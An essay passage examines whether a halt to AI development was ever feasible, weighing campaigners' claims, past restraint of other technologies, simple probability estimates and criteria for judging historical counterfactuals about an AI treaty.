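By the autumn of 2023, Connor Leahy, who ran the AI company Conjecture, and his colleague Gabriel Alfour had discussed pauses with people in AI safety, business and politics. They wrote that autumn that too many had told them that stopping progress towards human-level AI would be great but was infeasible. These people therefore advocated something more modest and were tactical about what they said, for fear of losing credibility. Leahy and Alfour called this lying. They also complained that other people now treated them as a minority voice, and that the companies racing to build AI used the silence against them.

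This testimony comes from campaigners, who did not say how many conversations they had in mind. Commenters offered other explanations. One wrote that a person can prefer a minimum wage of $20 an hour and honestly campaign for $15 because it is easier to get. This is a good answer to the charge of lying, but it still leaves one fewer person arguing for $20. Another commenter asked whether most people at the organisations concerned really believed that AI progress should stop. If they did not, their silence was not evidence that doubts about feasibility had discouraged them.

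*Have we already lost?* (2026) is more concrete about how the belief affected decisions. It describes the plan that, as its author understood it, people in AI safety were following in mid-2024. They would buy time, mostly through voluntary commitments by companies, then develop AI capable enough to help with research and use it to solve the remaining problems. The plan's first listed assumption was that a halt was infeasible in the immediate future. On that basis, people put their effort into Anthropic and into tests of dangerous capabilities. The author now thinks many of the policy plans failed. A commenter objected that the mid-2024 plan had belonged to one group, associated with the research centre Constellation, and that others in the field had worked to keep other plans viable.

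In *An easy coordination problem?*, Grace (2026) noted that Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Amodei all say AI poses a huge risk, and asked whether a pause would really fail to happen if the four of them discussed it and decided they wanted one. Anticipating objections about China, she asked whether none of them had its leader's phone number or anything he wanted.

The question is partly a joke, but anyone who calls such a pact infeasible should be able to name the obstacle. Some obstacles are real, since competition law may forbid the companies to agree, and the four men do not control Meta or the Chinese developers. But if the only obstacle is that each man expects the others to refuse, the four could still act together, which they have not tried to do.

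The writers who dismissed relinquishment in the 2000s have a strong defence against the charge that they brought about what they predicted. There were only a few dozen of them, and governments did not base their policies on what the Extropy Institute published. Joy reached a far larger audience in Wired, and no government took up his proposal either. Governments saw little reason to fear AI in that decade, so they would not have negotiated a treaty whatever anyone had written about feasibility. The people who thought a halt infeasible in 2024 could have reached that view on their own, by watching the companies compete.

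The defence works well for governments, but less well for the few people who might have started a campaign. Many of them had read Yudkowsky, and Dai's 2025 complaint was about this kind of influence. The dismissals may have delayed a campaign by some years, though nobody has measured this. Suppose they cut the chance of a serious attempt from 4 percent to 2 percent. The chance of no attempt would have risen from 96 to 98 percent, a difference too small for historians to detect. If p, the chance that a serious attempt would succeed, was 10 percent, the chance of a halt would have fallen by 0.2 percentage points. That would matter a great deal to anyone who thought, as Yudkowsky did, that humanity's survival was at stake.

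Merton's term "self-fulfilling prophecy" also applies only to a prediction that was false to begin with. If p was close to zero, the dismissers gave good advice when they told people to work on something else. Nobody can show that they made a self-fulfilling prophecy without first estimating p.

### Indirect evidence about success

People have tried smaller things than a worldwide halt. When OpenAI and Anthropic decided in 2026 to stop some of their work, the work stopped, so a company that tries to pause for a few weeks is almost sure to succeed. The signatories of the 2023 pause letter tried to stop several companies at once and failed. Someone who initially treats every success probability p from 0 to 1 as equally likely expects a success rate of one half. That estimate falls to one third after one failure and to 1/(n + 2) after n failures.

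But signing a letter is a very small effort. Estlund's definition includes not giving up, and Stemplowska also has a sustained effort in mind. A hundred failed petitions would show that petitions do not stop AI companies, but not what a great power could achieve with ten years of diplomacy.

Past successes at restraining other technologies are misleading in a different way, because governments tend to attempt restraint where they expect it to work. Suppose there are 20 dangerous technologies, and restraint would have an 80 percent chance of success for ten of them and a 10 percent chance for the other ten. Governments attempt eight of the easy cases and one of the hard ones. On average, 6.5 of the nine attempts succeed, or 72 percent. For the 11 technologies that nobody tried to restrain, the average chance of success is 23 percent. A grader should therefore lower the success rate of past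 attempts before applying it to AI, though by less if governments ignored AI for reasons unrelated to their chances of success.

The remaining method is to reason about attempts that never took place. Fischhoff recommended imagining such alternatives, but a careless writer can make almost any of them sound plausible. In 1996 Tetlock and the political scientist Aaron Belkin published six criteria for judging counterfactuals in world politics. One such counterfactual is that if Joy had founded a campaign for an AI treaty in 2000, the great powers would have agreed by 2020 to limit the largest training runs.

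- **Clarity.** The writer must specify what changes and what follows from it. This claim does so, with an organisation, two dates and a kind of limit.
- **Logical consistency.** The steps in between must fit together, and fit the change. This is the claim's worst fault. Campaigners in 2000 had no reason to ask for limits on large training runs, because Joy himself believed that dangerous technologies would need no large facilities.
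- **Historical consistency.** The writer should alter as few known facts as possible. Joy founding a campaign is a small change. An American government that welcomes foreign inspectors into its software companies is a large one, given that the United States rejected the biological weapons protocol in 2001 partly to protect companies' secrets.
- **Consistency with theory.** The steps should agree with well-established theory. In Grace's game, two rivals can both gain by holding back, but only if each thinks the danger is high enough. The campaign would have had to convince governments of the danger while AI was still unimpressive.
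- **Consistency with statistics.** The steps should agree with well-established regularities. Twenty years is not absurdly short, since the campaigns on CFCs and landmines took 13 and five. Two successes are not a statistical regularity, however, and both campaigns had visible damage to point to before states signed.
- **Projectability.** The reasoning should have implications that people can check against other events. If warnings from insiders can move the great powers once AI has done something alarming, the incidents of 2026 should have produced limits on training. By December they had produced a dialogue and a voluntary accord.

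Kurzweil's prediction that a ban would drive the work underground is also a counterfactual. It requires little change to history, and the Soviet biological weapons programme supports it. But if it is right, other bans should also have led to large underground efforts, and none is known to have followed the bans on cloning babies. The prediction also lacks important details, because Kurzweil did not say how much work would continue in secret or how fast it would go.

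The logical fault in the Joy counterfactual is that it requires campaigners to foresee which machines to ask about. This is the easiest fault to fix, because the imagined campaign could start in 2020, after OpenAI published its scaling laws, when campaigners could have known which machines those were.
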